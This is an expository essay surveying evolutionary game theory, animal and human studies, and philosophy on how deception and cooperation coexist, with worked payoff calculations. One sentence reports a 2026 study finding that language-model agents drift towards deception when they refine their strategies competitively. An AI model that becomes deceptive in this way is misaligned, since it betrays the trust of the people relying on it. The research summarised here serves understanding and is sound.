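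McNally and Jackson gave each species a cooperativeness score from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. They had complete data for 24 species: three prosimians (the group that includes lemurs), seven New World monkeys, ten Old World monkeys and four apes. Their regression controlled for the relative size of the neocortex, a part of the brain linked to intelligence, and for the number of papers on each species, because researchers record more anecdotes about animals they watch more. It also accounted for how the species are related, since closely related species are not independent evidence.

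The measure of deception was the logarithm of one plus its recorded frequency. Among free-ranging animals, each additional form of cooperation was associated with an increase of 0.96 (standard error 0.34, p = 0.010). When captive animals were included, the increase was 0.72 (standard error 0.23, p = 0.005). If the logarithms are natural, the first figure means that one plus the frequency is multiplied by about 2.6, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.3 to 5.3. Using neocortex volume instead of relative neocortex size gave almost the same estimates, 0.97 and 0.69.

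Relative neocortex size had no significant effect of its own, although Byrne and a colleague had earlier found that neocortex size predicted deception. Intelligence may still play a role, because the estimate for free-ranging animals was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.63, and a sizeable effect could easily have gone undetected in 24 species.

McNally and Jackson warn that the records are almost all anecdotes, open to conscious and unconscious bias, and describe the result as initial support for their hypothesis. Scoring each form of cooperation as present or absent is also crude. An observer who thinks of a species as socially clever may be quicker to see deception in an ambiguous act, and counting papers does not correct for this bias.

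Some of the deception in the records has little to do with cheating cooperators, since primates also deceive rivals and conceal mating. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* describes a chimpanzee that wiped the fear grin from its face before turning towards a challenger. Species with complicated social lives may simply have more occasions for both cooperation and deceit.

Even if the correlation is causal, it supports only the first half of this section's view, that cooperation breeds deceivers. The most deceptive species in the sample still cooperate, which fits a lasting mixture of cooperation and deception better than a collapse of cooperation. McNally and Jackson did not measure whether animals get better at spotting deception as it becomes more common.

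### An arms race in reading minds

Deceivers can improve as well, and McNally and Jackson suggested that future models should let deception and detection evolve against each other. Neither requires much thought. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* points out that an animal can deceive by learning how others respond to its behaviour, without any idea of what they believe. But being able to work out what a partner believes should make an agent better at misleading others and harder to mislead.

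Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and researchers often divide it into levels. A customer at the lowest level accepts a seller's advice without question. A seller one level up realises this and recommends a cheap book first to win her confidence. A customer at the next level expects this and gives the first recommendation little weight, and a seller at a still higher level plans for that.

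The computer scientist Stefan Sarkadi modelled this contest in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023). In his Evolutionary Deception Game, deceivers and investigators have different levels of theory of mind, and strategies spread through social learning. Investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them. Neither side could therefore stay ahead at a fixed level, and the resulting cycle of dominance favoured more sophisticated reasoning. Additional levels affected the two sides unequally, and the outcome also depended on population size and on how agents learned from each other. Sarkadi concluded that theory of mind is both a means of deception and a defence against it. In McNally and Jackson's terms, q rises when deceivers move up a level and falls again when investigators do.

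Thinking at a higher level also has a cost. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) includes this cost in a model where agents with more cognitive ability can sometimes deceive those with less. When deception succeeds, the deceiver sees what its opponent wants and chooses what the opponent will believe. When it fails, each sees the other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the cost of a higher cognitive level divided by its chance of deceiving an opponent at the lowest level, using the level that makes this ratio smallest. An efficient outcome, which maximises the players' total payoff, is stable only if a player's gain from deviating is less than this effective cost.

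In the donation game, a player who defects against a cooperator gains c, which is 0.5 with the payoffs above. If a higher level costs 0.1 and deceives half the time, the effective cost is 0.2, which is less than that gain, so cooperation is unstable. McNally and Jackson's deceivers could not invade with the same success rate, because cooperators in that model usually refuse to cooperate with a deceiver they detect. In Heller and Mohlin's model, a deceiver that fails can go back to cooperating and loses only the cost of its extra ability.

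Heller and Mohlin also found that universal defection isn't stable in games of this kind. Newcomers who recognise each other can cooperate among themselves and treat everyone else as the residents do, so they earn more than the residents. If deception reduced fitness only slightly, the population would then have no stable state, whereas McNally and Jackson's population stays in universal defection once it reaches it.

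Nitay Alon, who studies theory of mind in people and machines, disputes the idea of an ever-escalating arms race. In *AI and Theory of Mind*, a 2026 interview with AIhub, he asked why people don't have unlimited theory of mind if there is one, and answered that too much of it does harm. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues simulated agents with different depths of reasoning. Deep reasoning helped agents deceive and be reasonably sceptical, but those that reasoned too deeply for their situation saw hostile intentions where there were none.

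An agent may also be able to defend itself without becoming as sophisticated as its deceiver. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) describes agents that notice when their predictions about a partner keep failing, without needing to work out how the partner is deceiving them. In games where the players' interests partly overlap, these agents then stop cooperating permanently, and the threat of this discourages a cleverer partner from deceiving them.

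Such a threat works only on a partner that cares about its own payoff. In *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) note that a deceiver who mainly wants to do better than others may accept a loss to inflict a larger one, and is probably impossible to deter. They cite earlier work in which deception was evolutionarily stable only among agents with this competitive aim.

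The fact that people have theory of mind is not strong evidence that deception produced it. *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (2012) explains it as an adaptation to strategic situations that keep changing. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) found that agents who infer others' preferences and strategies can outcompete simpler strategies and sustain cooperation in a wider range of games. An arms race is easier to observe in software, and *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that language-model agents drift towards deception when they refine their own strategies in competition.

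### How much detection has to improve

The main reply to the view that deceivers undermine cooperation is that deceivers become easier to spot as they multiply, so their numbers fall before cooperation collapses. McNally and Jackson's model supports this reply, but only if detection improves a great deal. If detection rises in proportion to the deceivers' share but reaches only 80% when everyone deceives, then with d = 0.1 deceivers earn more than cooperators in every mixture, and cooperation collapses. A lasting mixture requires detection to reach at least 89%.

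Cooperators also have to act on what they detect. If they helped known defectors 30% of the time instead of 20%, cooperation would collapse at d = 0.1 even with the original rule for learning. *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) found in a spatial model that identifying defectors more accurately does not always favour cooperators.

The equations also assume that detection adjusts immediately to the current number of deceivers. Real cooperators need time to learn, and what they learn from one deceiver must help them recognise others. If deceivers use a new trick, cooperators may have to learn again from the beginning.

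Evidence on people gives some reason for doubt. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, reviews research showing that people who judge honesty from cues such as facial expressions do only slightly better than chance. According to one theory he discusses, people believe what they hear until something in the context makes them suspicious. Another holds that lying takes no more mental effort than telling the truth, so liars may show few signs of strain that others could learn to recognise. The biologist Robert Trivers thought that deliberate lying produces such signs, but that people who deceive themselves can avoid them. Better detection could then favour deceivers who seem sincere instead of reducing deception. People may detect lies better by comparing a claim with what they already know, but more deception helps them do this only if it also gives them more information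 to compare.

Cooperators can also wrongly suspect honest partners, but those in McNally and Jackson's model never do. If they wrongly refused each other 10% of the time, the balance at d = 0.1 would shift from 50% cooperators to 37.5%, and the average payoff would fall from 0.35 to 0.18.

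## The view that deceivers and cooperators can last together

McNally and Jackson's half-and-half mixture of cooperators and deceivers lasts only because cooperators get better at spotting deceivers as deceivers become more common. In *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014), the physicists Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc studied what happens when cooperators never learn and hiding always works. Cooperators can still survive alongside deceivers, but only when players interact with their neighbours rather than the whole population. Open defectors often survive too, and the three strategies can then keep replacing one another.

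### The cycle in a mixed population

In this model, cooperators recognise an open defector with probability u and refuse to help it. Deceivers lose d in every meeting to look cooperative, and cooperators always help them. Szolnoki and Perc fix b − c at 1, so c alone sets how strong the temptation to defect is. They use c = 0.3 for a moderate dilemma and c = 0.7 for a strong one. If x, y and z are the shares of cooperators, deceivers and open defectors, the average payoffs are:

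π(cooperator) = x − cy − (1 − u)cz

π(deceiver) = bx − d

π(open defector) = (1 − u)bx

As in McNally and Jackson's model, deceivers replace cooperators when hiding lowers the deceivers' payoff by little enough (here, when d is less than c), and open defectors replace deceivers once few cooperators are left to deceive. Cooperators replace open defectors if they start out numerous enough and recognise enough of the defectors. This pattern is called cyclic dominance and has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors.

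The three strategies earn the same at one particular mixture. A deceiver and an open defector do equally well when the extra help that hiding brings, ubx, equals its cost d, so the cooperators' share must be d/(ub). The other two shares follow from the payoffs. For c = 0.3 and b = 1.3:

| Cost of deceiving d | Recognition u | Cooperators | Deceivers | Open defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 4% | 13% | 83% |
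| 0.2 | 100% | 15% | 51% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 26% | 19% | 56% |

Quadrupling the payoff that deceivers lose by hiding raises their share from 13% to 51%. When hiding takes more from their payoff, there must be more cooperators before it is worth doing, and more cooperators mean fewer open defectors, who are the deceivers' main competitors. Better recognition lowers the cooperators' share, from 26% to 15% as u rises from 60% to 100%. Recognition works only on open defectors, so improving it makes hiding more valuable, and fewer cooperators are then enough to support deceivers.

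In a mixed population this balance does not last. Under the replicator equation, any small disturbance grows. Unless recognition is perfect, the population ends in open defection, as in McNally and Jackson's model with a fixed detection rate. Even at the balance point, average payoffs can be very low. When recognition is perfect, all three strategies earn zero on average, the same as if everyone defected openly.

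### The cycle among neighbours

Szolnoki and Perc then put the players on a square grid, where each plays with its four neighbours and copies only them. They used the Fermi rule with strong selection (β = 10) and grids of up to 36 million players. When deception reduces a deceiver's payoff only slightly and recognition is good, waves of each strategy move across the grid. Cooperators spread into areas of open defection, open defectors into areas held by deceivers, and deceivers into areas of cooperation. Each strategy is always advancing somewhere, so none disappears.

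In the moderate dilemma (c = 0.3), open defectors take over the grid when recognition (u) is poor, however large the payoff deduction for deceiving (d). In a narrow range of higher u, cooperators survive beside them by forming clusters. Cooperators take over when u is above 0.2664 and d is above 0.401. When d is lower and u is high enough, deceivers also survive, either with both cooperators and open defectors or with cooperators alone.

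Deceivers can therefore survive on the grid at costs well above 0.3, the limit in a mixed population. A lone deceiver among cooperators can exploit four neighbours, while each of those neighbours has only three cooperators to exchange help with. At d = 0.4, the deceiver earns 3.6 from its four games and each neighbour earns 2.7.

Both odd effects in the table also appear on the grid. With perfect recognition, raising d from zero makes deceivers more common until open defectors die out, after which raising d further makes deceivers rarer. At d = 0.2, better recognition reduces the number of open defectors, but deceivers take their place and the share of cooperators hardly changes. *Information-theoretic models of deception*, which simulated repeated prisoner's dilemmas to study the spread of fake news, also found that the cost of deceiving strongly affected whether deception could establish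 itself and persist.

The strong dilemma (c = 0.7) has a sharper boundary. Without deceivers, open defectors take over when u is below 0.5231 and cooperators when it is above. With deceivers, the grid passes from open defection to full cooperation as recognition improves, but at still higher u the deceivers return and all three strategies coexist. Cooperators therefore do better with moderate than with perfect recognition. When d is 0.05, the swings between strategies grow as u falls towards the edge of the three-way mixture. A larger grid does not damp them, and the deceivers eventually die out.

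Comparison with a grid that has no deceivers does not support Szolnoki and Perc's suggestion that faking cooperation "may actually beget cooperation". In the strong dilemma, cooperators fill the whole grid without deceivers at any u above 0.5231, so adding deceivers can only reduce their share. When cooperators fill the grid at moderate u with deceivers added, the deceivers have died out and the cooperators have beaten the open defectors, as they would have done anyway.

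The results for the moderate dilemma are much the same. Above u = 0.2664, cooperators fill the grid if deception lowers deceivers' payoffs too much for them to survive, and share it with deceivers if the reduction is small. The only possible exception is the narrow range in which cooperators and open defectors coexist. But when deceivers first appear there, open defectors become more common because they can now exploit the deceivers' disadvantage. None of the reported results shows deceivers raising the share of cooperators. Where cooperators and deceivers coexist, cooperation survives, but at a lower level than it would reach without deception.

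### Which lies persist

A deceiver in this model always harms the partner it fools, but many lies are harmless or even help the person who hears them. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019) uses a game in which a sender rolls a die and reports a number, and a receiver guesses what the die showed. Both players get nothing if the guess is correct, but a wrong guess gives each a payoff that may be positive or negative, which produces four kinds of lie.

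| Kind of lie | Effect of a wrong guess on the sender | Effect on the receiver | What most players end up doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Gain | Loss | Lying and disbelieving |
| Altruistic white | Loss | Gain | Lying and disbelieving |
| Pareto white | Gain | Gain | Depends on the payoffs |
| Spiteful | Loss | Loss | Telling the truth and believing |

Black lies are the closest to hidden defection. In theory, they reach equilibrium when senders tell the truth one time in six. A message is then no more likely to be right than a blind guess, so it carries no information. In the simulations, senders often lied even more, and nearly everyone lied and disbelieved. Receivers are then slightly better off, because a report that is almost always false rules out one number, which raises their chance of guessing correctly from 1/6 to about 1/5.

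Liars did best when they had almost nothing to gain. When a successful lie gained the sender about 0.01 and the receiver lost 0.5, nearly all players lied and nearly all believed what they heard. This is likely because disbelief dies out early, while many messages are still true, and players who only copy each other cannot bring it back. If so, this outcome would probably end if players occasionally tried disbelieving.

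Who meets whom also affects how common lies are, but networks do not always favour honesty. In *Lying on networks*, Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2020) repeated the simulations on a ring of players and on small-world networks, which add a few long-distance links to the ring. Black lies were less common on small-world networks than in a mixed population, but only if the sender gained less than the receiver lost. Pareto white lies became more common on these networks when the sender gained slightly more than the receiver.

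White lies may also help hold a network together. Iñiguez, Govezensky and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Deception in Social Networks*, simulated agents who hold a private opinion and state a public one. The agents are honest with neighbours they share a contact with, but may lie to the rest. A white lie moves the stated opinion towards the listener's, while an antisocial lie moves it away. Links weaken and break when agents appear to disagree.

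With white lies, the network formed small, close groups of honest agents, connected by weak links between liars. When antisocial lying was at its maximum, almost every agent became isolated. Moderately deceptive agents were the most important bridges between groups, while completely dishonest ones ended up at the margins. The contrast between white and antisocial lies is partly built into the model, which defines white lies as statements of agreement and makes agreement preserve links. The types of liar were also fixed, so the simulation cannot show which of them would spread.

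In *Dynamics of deceptive interactions in social networks*, Barrio, Govezensky and colleagues (2015) let each agent decide in every exchange whether to lie, by weighing the benefits and risks. Many agents told white lies all the time, some were always honest, and antisocial lies were rare and intermittent. There were slightly fewer liars when nobody punished lying. Honest agents and liars coexisted, but most of the lies were closer to politeness than to taking a benefit and giving nothing back. The agents also decided whether to lie using a formula that rewards fitting in, rather than by copying whoever earned more.

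*The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model* (Hartvigsen, 2026) tests whether lying about one's conduct can coexist with honesty. Players on a 40 by 40 grid use tit-for-tat, but they have to ask each neighbour for its last move. Each player is by nature a cooperator or a defector and has its own probability of answering truthfully, which can change by 0.05 when a neighbour's offspring replaces the player.

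Every run ended with only cooperators or only defectors. Cooperators evolved towards telling the truth, and defectors towards lying. In runs that started with equal numbers of each, truthful cooperators took over if players initially told the truth 75% of the time, but lying defectors took over if they initially told it 65% of the time. Whether players met their neighbours or random opponents made little difference.

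The populations of liars scored surprisingly well, averaging 20 points a round, compared with 24 for truthful cooperators and 8 for players who always defect against each other. A lying defector earns 5 points each time it tricks one of its four neighbours into cooperating, and nothing when a neighbour then tricks it in the same way. With these payoffs, taking turns at exploitation is almost as good as cooperating. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, taking turns would be worth only half as much as mutual cooperation.

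Hartvigsen calls both final populations stable, but also calculates that a single lying defector could invade truthful cooperators. The paper's payoffs support the possibility of invasion, since the defector would score 32 and each cooperator next to it 21. Cooperators and defectors never mutate into each other in this model, so a population of cooperators stays cooperative partly because no defector can arise. Lies about past conduct either disappear or take over, so the result counts against lasting coexistence.

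### Whether an expected lie still deceives

If lies persist, listeners may come to expect them and discount what they hear. Philosophers disagree about whether such lies are still deceptive. The usual example is the female *Photuris* firefly, which copies the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eats the males that respond. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, a forum post about this puzzle, works through a similar case with numbers. A male entering an area has a 1/3 chance of finding a mate, a 1/6 chance of finding a predator and a 1/2 chance of finding nothing. If only mates have flashed in the past, a flash makes him certain that he has found a mate, so a predator that flashes has clearly deceived him.

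Suppose males then adapt to predators that flash as often as mates do. After a flash, there is now a 2/3 chance of a mate and a 1/3 chance of a predator. When the flash comes from a predator, it doubles the male's estimate of the danger, from 1/6 to 1/3, and brings him closer to the truth. He may still approach, because the chance of a mate has doubled too.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms would still call this deception. In his 2010 book *Signals*, he defined a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. If a sender uses such a signal systematically, benefiting itself and harming the receiver, the signal is deceptive, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The predator's flash qualifies because it raises the probability that a mate is present when none is.

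Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that this definition covers too much. They imagine a ball hidden under one of three cups. If an observer sees that the third cup is empty, the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two cups is also empty, so by Skyrms's definition the observer has been misled, although she has learned something. Fallis and Lewis count a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. By this standard, the predator's flash is sneaky but no longer deceptive once males have adapted to it.

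Fallis and Lewis also reject Skyrms's test of whether the sender benefits, which compares the sender's payoff with what she would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of their examples, a misleading signal earns the sender 4. She would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth, but an uninformative signal would have earned her 12. They argue that misleading the receiver in such a case may be a mistake that selection would remove.

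Their standard of accuracy has its own problems, as readers of the forum post pointed out. Suppose 49% of people are good and truthful, 49% are bad and truthful, and 2% are bad and lie about it. If a stranger says he is good, the chance that he is good rises from 49% to 96%. If he is one of the liars, the listener has become much more confident of something false, even though she knows exactly how many liars there are. Yet the chance that he is a liar has also risen, from 2% to 4%. Whether her beliefs have become more accurate depends on whether the possible states are just "good" and "bad", or whether liars count as a separate state.

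The same ambiguity affects the cooperative appearance of deceivers in Szolnoki and Perc's model. At d = 0.2 with perfect recognition, seeing that a partner looks cooperative raises the chance that the partner is a cooperator from 15% to 23%, and the chance that the partner is a deceiver from 51% to 77%. When the partner is a deceiver, this moves a player's estimate of which of the three strategies the partner uses towards the truth, but moves her estimate of whether the partner will help away from it. A player deciding whether to cooperate needs to know whether the partner will help, so the second estimate is the better guide to whether she has been deceived.

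Even with the states fixed, different measures of accuracy can disagree. In another reader's example, someone asks a witness where to find an object that is equally likely to lie in any of four directions. Two-thirds of witnesses are helpful, and the rest point the opposite way. If the object is in the north and a hostile witness says south, the probability of north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability of south rises to 2/3, so the seeker heads directly away from the object. This is an improvement if accuracy depends only on the probability of the true state, but a loss under the Brier score, which also penalises confidence in false states (the error rises from 0.75 to 0.89). Fallis and Lewis leave open which measure is right, and the verdict on cases like this one depends on the answer.

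Another solution is to give signals a meaning apart from the probabilities they convey. According to the forum post, Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, derive a signal's meaning from situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. The flash then means "mate" because fireflies that both want to mate use it that way, and a predator that uses it sends a falsehood no matter how many males expect it to. Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, later offered their own account of content, under which mimicry misleads and deceives. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes between lying, deception and the damage that results. Lying depends on the accepted meanings of messages, while deception depends on how the audience interprets them. Under these definitions, both can persist in equilibrium.

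Expecting deception also need not mean correcting for it, as the warned readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment showed.

### Deception as part of a fair bargain

In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez argues that looking at one signal at a time can make a fair arrangement seem exploitative. The argument uses a game devised by Skyrms, which Fallis and Lewis illustrate with an imaginary species. Equal numbers of females are terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic, and a male chooses where to mate after receiving a signal. Males prefer to mate on dry land with terrestrial females and in water with amphibious ones, but both types of female prefer the beach. Aquatic females can mate only in water.

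Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal. The male can't tell them apart, so he goes to the beach. Skyrms calls this signal deceptive, because it raises the probability of a false type and the male would do better if he knew the true one. The average payoffs give a different impression:

| Arrangement | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 4 | 6.7 |
| Two types share a signal | 10 | 8.7 |
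| Every female reveals her type | 4.7 | 10 |

Both sides do much better with the shared signal than with no communication. The female gains more from it than the male does. But full disclosure favours the male just as strongly, and nobody would say he had manipulated her. Martínez concludes that the two sides jointly run a communication channel, and that one should judge the whole set of signals and responses by how well it serves both.

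A compromise halfway between the last two rows gives the female 7.3 and the male 9.3. Martínez shows that the two can reach this compromise with a code in which terrestrial females use the beach signal 70% of the time and amphibious females use it 30% of the time. When an amphibious female uses the beach signal, the probability that she is amphibious falls from 33% to 30%. The signal is therefore misleading even by Fallis and Lewis's stricter standard, although it is part of a compromise that treats both sides equally.

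However, the same payoffs are possible without misleading anyone in that stricter sense. If terrestrial and amphibious females each used the beach signal half the time and otherwise revealed their type, the average payoffs would again be 7.3 and 9.3, and no signal would make the male's estimate less accurate. The argument is therefore stronger against Skyrms's definition, under which the shared beach signal would still be deceptive, than against the idea that deception requires a loss of accuracy.

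Martínez also acknowledges that none of the even-handed compromises is an equilibrium. A female could do better by using the beach signal more often, so a population whose members copy success would drift away from the fair code unless something else kept it there. Communication can still be useful when deception persists. *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* describes games in which deceptive signals are arbitrarily frequent without destroying the flow of information. In the hidden donation game, though, the two sides have much less to bargain over, because a deceived cooperator loses c and gets nothing back.

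## The view that cooperation depends on reading a partner's character

A shopper who deals with a seller only once can't learn from earlier purchases or respond to cheating by withholding later ones. She can still cooperate safely if she can tell beforehand what the seller is disposed to do. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that this possibility makes honesty rational.

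Gauthier was answering the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who accepts that agreements are useful but asks why anyone should keep one when breaking it would benefit them more. He compared a straightforward maximiser, which always does what best serves its own interest, with a constrained maximiser, which gives up a larger gain for itself for the sake of a fair outcome that benefits everyone, provided it expects its partner to do the same. A constrained maximiser is a conditional cooperator that responds to its partner's disposition, whereas tit-for-tat responds to its partner's last move.

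Maximisers would always do better than conditional cooperators if nobody could see dispositions. If everyone could see them perfectly, conditional cooperators would cooperate only with each other, and maximisers would get none of the benefits of cooperation. Gauthier thought that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

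### How well agents must recognise each other

Let x be the share of conditional cooperators, m the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a maximiser for a cooperator and helps it. In all other meetings, both sides defect. The average payoffs in a single donation game are:

π(conditional cooperator) = mx(b − c) − q(1 − x)c

π(maximiser) = qxb

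Conditional cooperators earn more when

m/q > 1 + c / [x(b − c)]

In Gauthier's example, exploiting a cooperator yields 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3 and being exploited 0. These are the payoffs of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, after adding 1 to each and dividing by 3. Suppose half the population are conditional cooperators and the rest are maximisers. If two conditional cooperators recognise each other with probability m, and a maximiser fools a conditional cooperator with probability q, conditional cooperators average 1/3 + m/6 − q/6 and maximisers average 1/3 + q/3. Conditional cooperators therefore do better only if m is more than three times q.

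The required ratio depends on how common cooperators are and how much cooperation is worth:

| Share of conditional cooperators | Smallest m/q when b = 2c | Smallest m/q when b = 5c |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.3 |

If m and q stay fixed, a population has a threshold like the one for tit-for-tat. With b = 2c and a ratio of 6, conditional cooperators take over if they start above 20% of the population and die out if they start below. A lone conditional cooperator among maximisers has nobody to cooperate with and sometimes helps a maximiser by mistake. Translucency can therefore protect cooperation that already exists, but it doesn't explain how cooperation began.

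Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added a case that Gauthier had left out, in which only one of two conditional cooperators recognises the other and is exploited by accident. This doesn't change the formula for the donation game if m is each agent's own chance of recognising the other. Over many meetings, an agent benefits from such accidents as often as it is exploited, so its average payoff from other conditional cooperators is still m(b − c).

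The ratio is hard to reach if people have met only briefly. Suppose an agent judges both dispositions correctly 55% of the time, which is roughly what "slightly better than chance" means in the lie-detection research that Sarkadi reviews. Then m/q is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, and b must be more than 5.5 times c even if nearly everyone cooperates. People may judge old acquaintances better, but they can then also rely on how those acquaintances have behaved in the past.

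According to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010), philosophers have mainly doubted that self-interested agents would choose a disposition that constrains their later choices, and Gauthier never specified how they would do it. A self-interested agent has every reason to drop the disposition once its partner has cooperated. Franssen concluded that Gauthier's argument fails as an account of strategic choice, and arguably holds only for a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Gauthier had given up this account of rationality by 2013.

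These objections matter less in evolutionary game theory, where all the agents are rule-followers. They don't have to choose a disposition, because agents with the more successful one become more common. The harder problem is that selection also favours maximisers who are better at passing for cooperators, so q need not stay low.

Translucency can also apply to intentions rather than lasting dispositions. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), Halpern and Pass describe players who believe that a decision to defect may leak to the other player, who would then defect too. In the donation game, a player who cooperates earns b − c, and one who defects expects (1 − α)b, where α is the chance of a leak. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when α is at least c/b, which is one half when b = 2c. In repeated play, the chance of another round must exceed the same ratio to sustain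 cooperation.

Capraro and Halpern used this idea in *Translucent Players* (2014) to explain several regularities in experiments on social dilemmas. In their model, cooperation depends on how likely players think it is that their intentions will leak. A false belief in leaks would sustain cooperation just as well as a true one in a single experiment. But the false belief would gradually disappear from a population whose members copy successful agents, because agents who realised that their intentions were hidden could defect safely and would earn more.

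### Honest agents who have to look

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), the economist Robert Frank offered a reason why some dispositions might be hard to hide. He pointed out that a blush can give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but someone known to blush has a great advantage where others need to trust him. A conscience can then benefit its owner, because it binds him to actions he will later wish to avoid and shows others that he is bound.

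Frank also considered the case where reading such signs takes effort. Honest agents stop looking for the signs when nearly everyone is honest, and dishonest agents then spread. Once there are enough dishonest agents, looking becomes worthwhile again. His model therefore predicts a lasting mixture of honest and dishonest agents.

In the donation game, suppose that an honest agent can learn a partner's disposition with certainty by giving up ε of its payoff, and let x now be the share of honest agents. Honest agents who check help only other honest agents and earn x(b − c) − ε. Those who don't check help everyone and earn bx − c. Checking is better when c(1 − x) > ε. If c = 1 and ε = 0.25, that is when more than a quarter of the population is dishonest.

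With b = 2, the population balances at 75% honest agents, a third of whom don't look. Everyone earns 0.5, half of what they would earn if all were honest and nobody looked. Making character easier to read reduces dishonesty but can't eliminate it as long as looking lowers an agent's payoff. At ε = 0.1, a tenth of the population is still dishonest.

This balance is stable only if honest agents start or stop looking as soon as doing so benefits them. If looking is instead a habit that spreads by copying, then under the replicator equation the population swings further and further from the balance until everyone is dishonest. McNally and Jackson's mixture of cooperators and deceivers needed a similarly prompt response.

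### Secret handshakes and their mimics

A new signal can get cooperation started. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), Robson imagined mutants in a population that has settled on a poor outcome. The mutants carry a signal that does not lower their fitness, and they respond to it in others. They treat everyone without the signal as the rest of the population does, so they do no worse in those encounters, but they reach the better outcome with each other. Robson called this signal the secret handshake.

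Defectors cannot exploit handshaking mutants, because no defector uses their signal yet and so the mutants help none of them. In Gauthier's terms, q starts at zero. With b = 2, c = 1, 100 agents and β = 0.1, a single handshaker takes over with probability 0.025, two and a half times the neutral probability. Among constant defectors, a tit-for-tat player whose checks reduce its payoff takes over with probability only 0.011, partly because it helps each defector once before learning anything.

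It doesn't stay there, because a mimic that gives the handshake and then defects earns about 2 among handshakers, who earn about 1, and takes over with probability 0.097. A constant defector has the same chance among blind cooperators, since trusting a signal that anyone can copy leaves agents as exposed as trusting everyone. Robson concluded that in a single prisoner's dilemma the better outcome can arise but cannot last. In a coordination game such as the stag hunt it can last, because a mimic who failed to hunt the stag with the others would lower its own payoff. Robson also thought that the argument made cooperation "ultimately inevitable" when the dilemma is repeated.

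Once mimics have taken over, a new handshake can spread as the old one did. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) studied the resulting cycle with signals that reduce the sender's payoff. They found that cooperation occurs half the time on average as mutations become extremely rare. In the abstract of the version published in 2001, they claim only that it occurs "a positive fraction of the time". Their simulations with more frequent mutations produced long spells of cooperation, especially when mutual cooperation was much better than mutual defection and the gain from defecting alone was small. In some cases, though, a larger reward for defecting alone increased cooperation.

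How often agents cooperate also depends on how many signals there are. Suppose signals are free, and every agent sends one and either always defects or cooperates only with those who send the same signal. If agents rarely experiment, and are equally likely to try any of these strategies when they do, the population above cooperates about 20% of the time with two signals, 50% with five and 69% with ten. With more signals, experimenters are more likely to find an unused handshake than the one strategy that exploits the current handshake, which is to send its signal and defect.

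Mimicry would not matter if agents could identify each other's strategies directly. Levine and Pesendorfer (1999), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, studied agents who mostly imitate existing strategies and can find out before a meeting how an opponent will behave. In the long run, these populations settle on pure strategies, and if one strategy beats every other in pairwise contests, only that strategy survives. An agent who cooperates only with its own kind and defects against the rest never earns less than its opponent in such a contest, if it always recognises its own kind.

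When cooperators recognise each other by a signal, or handshake, the handshake is safe only if faking it lowers the mimic's payoff by more than c, the payoff a helper gives up. A real preference for helping benefits the person who has it only if others can tell it from a pretended one. Goodman (2023) argues that mimicry is a problem for any theory in which cooperation depends on people's concern for others, and that such theories need some revision.

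### When preferences themselves evolve

Gauthier allowed only two dispositions, and Robson's mutants had fixed rules for responding to signals. Economists have since let agents have any preferences. An agent acts on what it wants, which may include fairness or revenge, but its actual payoff determines whether others copy it. A preference that seems to lower its owner's payoff can then spread if it makes partners treat the owner better.

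In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya examined how the outcome depends on whether agents can see each other's preferences. When they can, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual cooperation. A population of defectors is unstable because newcomers can recognise each other's preferences and cooperate among themselves, as handshakers do. When preferences are invisible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could earn more by changing only its own move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

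For outcomes in which everyone plays a single action, these conclusions also hold when agents see each other's preferences almost always or almost never. The one important exception is that an inefficient equilibrium that is stable when preferences are completely hidden can become unstable if agents see them even very rarely.

In these models, the researchers choose how visible preferences are. Heller and Mohlin instead let the ability to hide them evolve. Each agent has a set of preferences and a cognitive level n of 1 or higher. An agent at level n has its payoff reduced by d(n), which is zero at level 1 and grows without limit as n increases. It can deceive only agents at lower levels, and succeeds against a level-1 agent with probability q(n).

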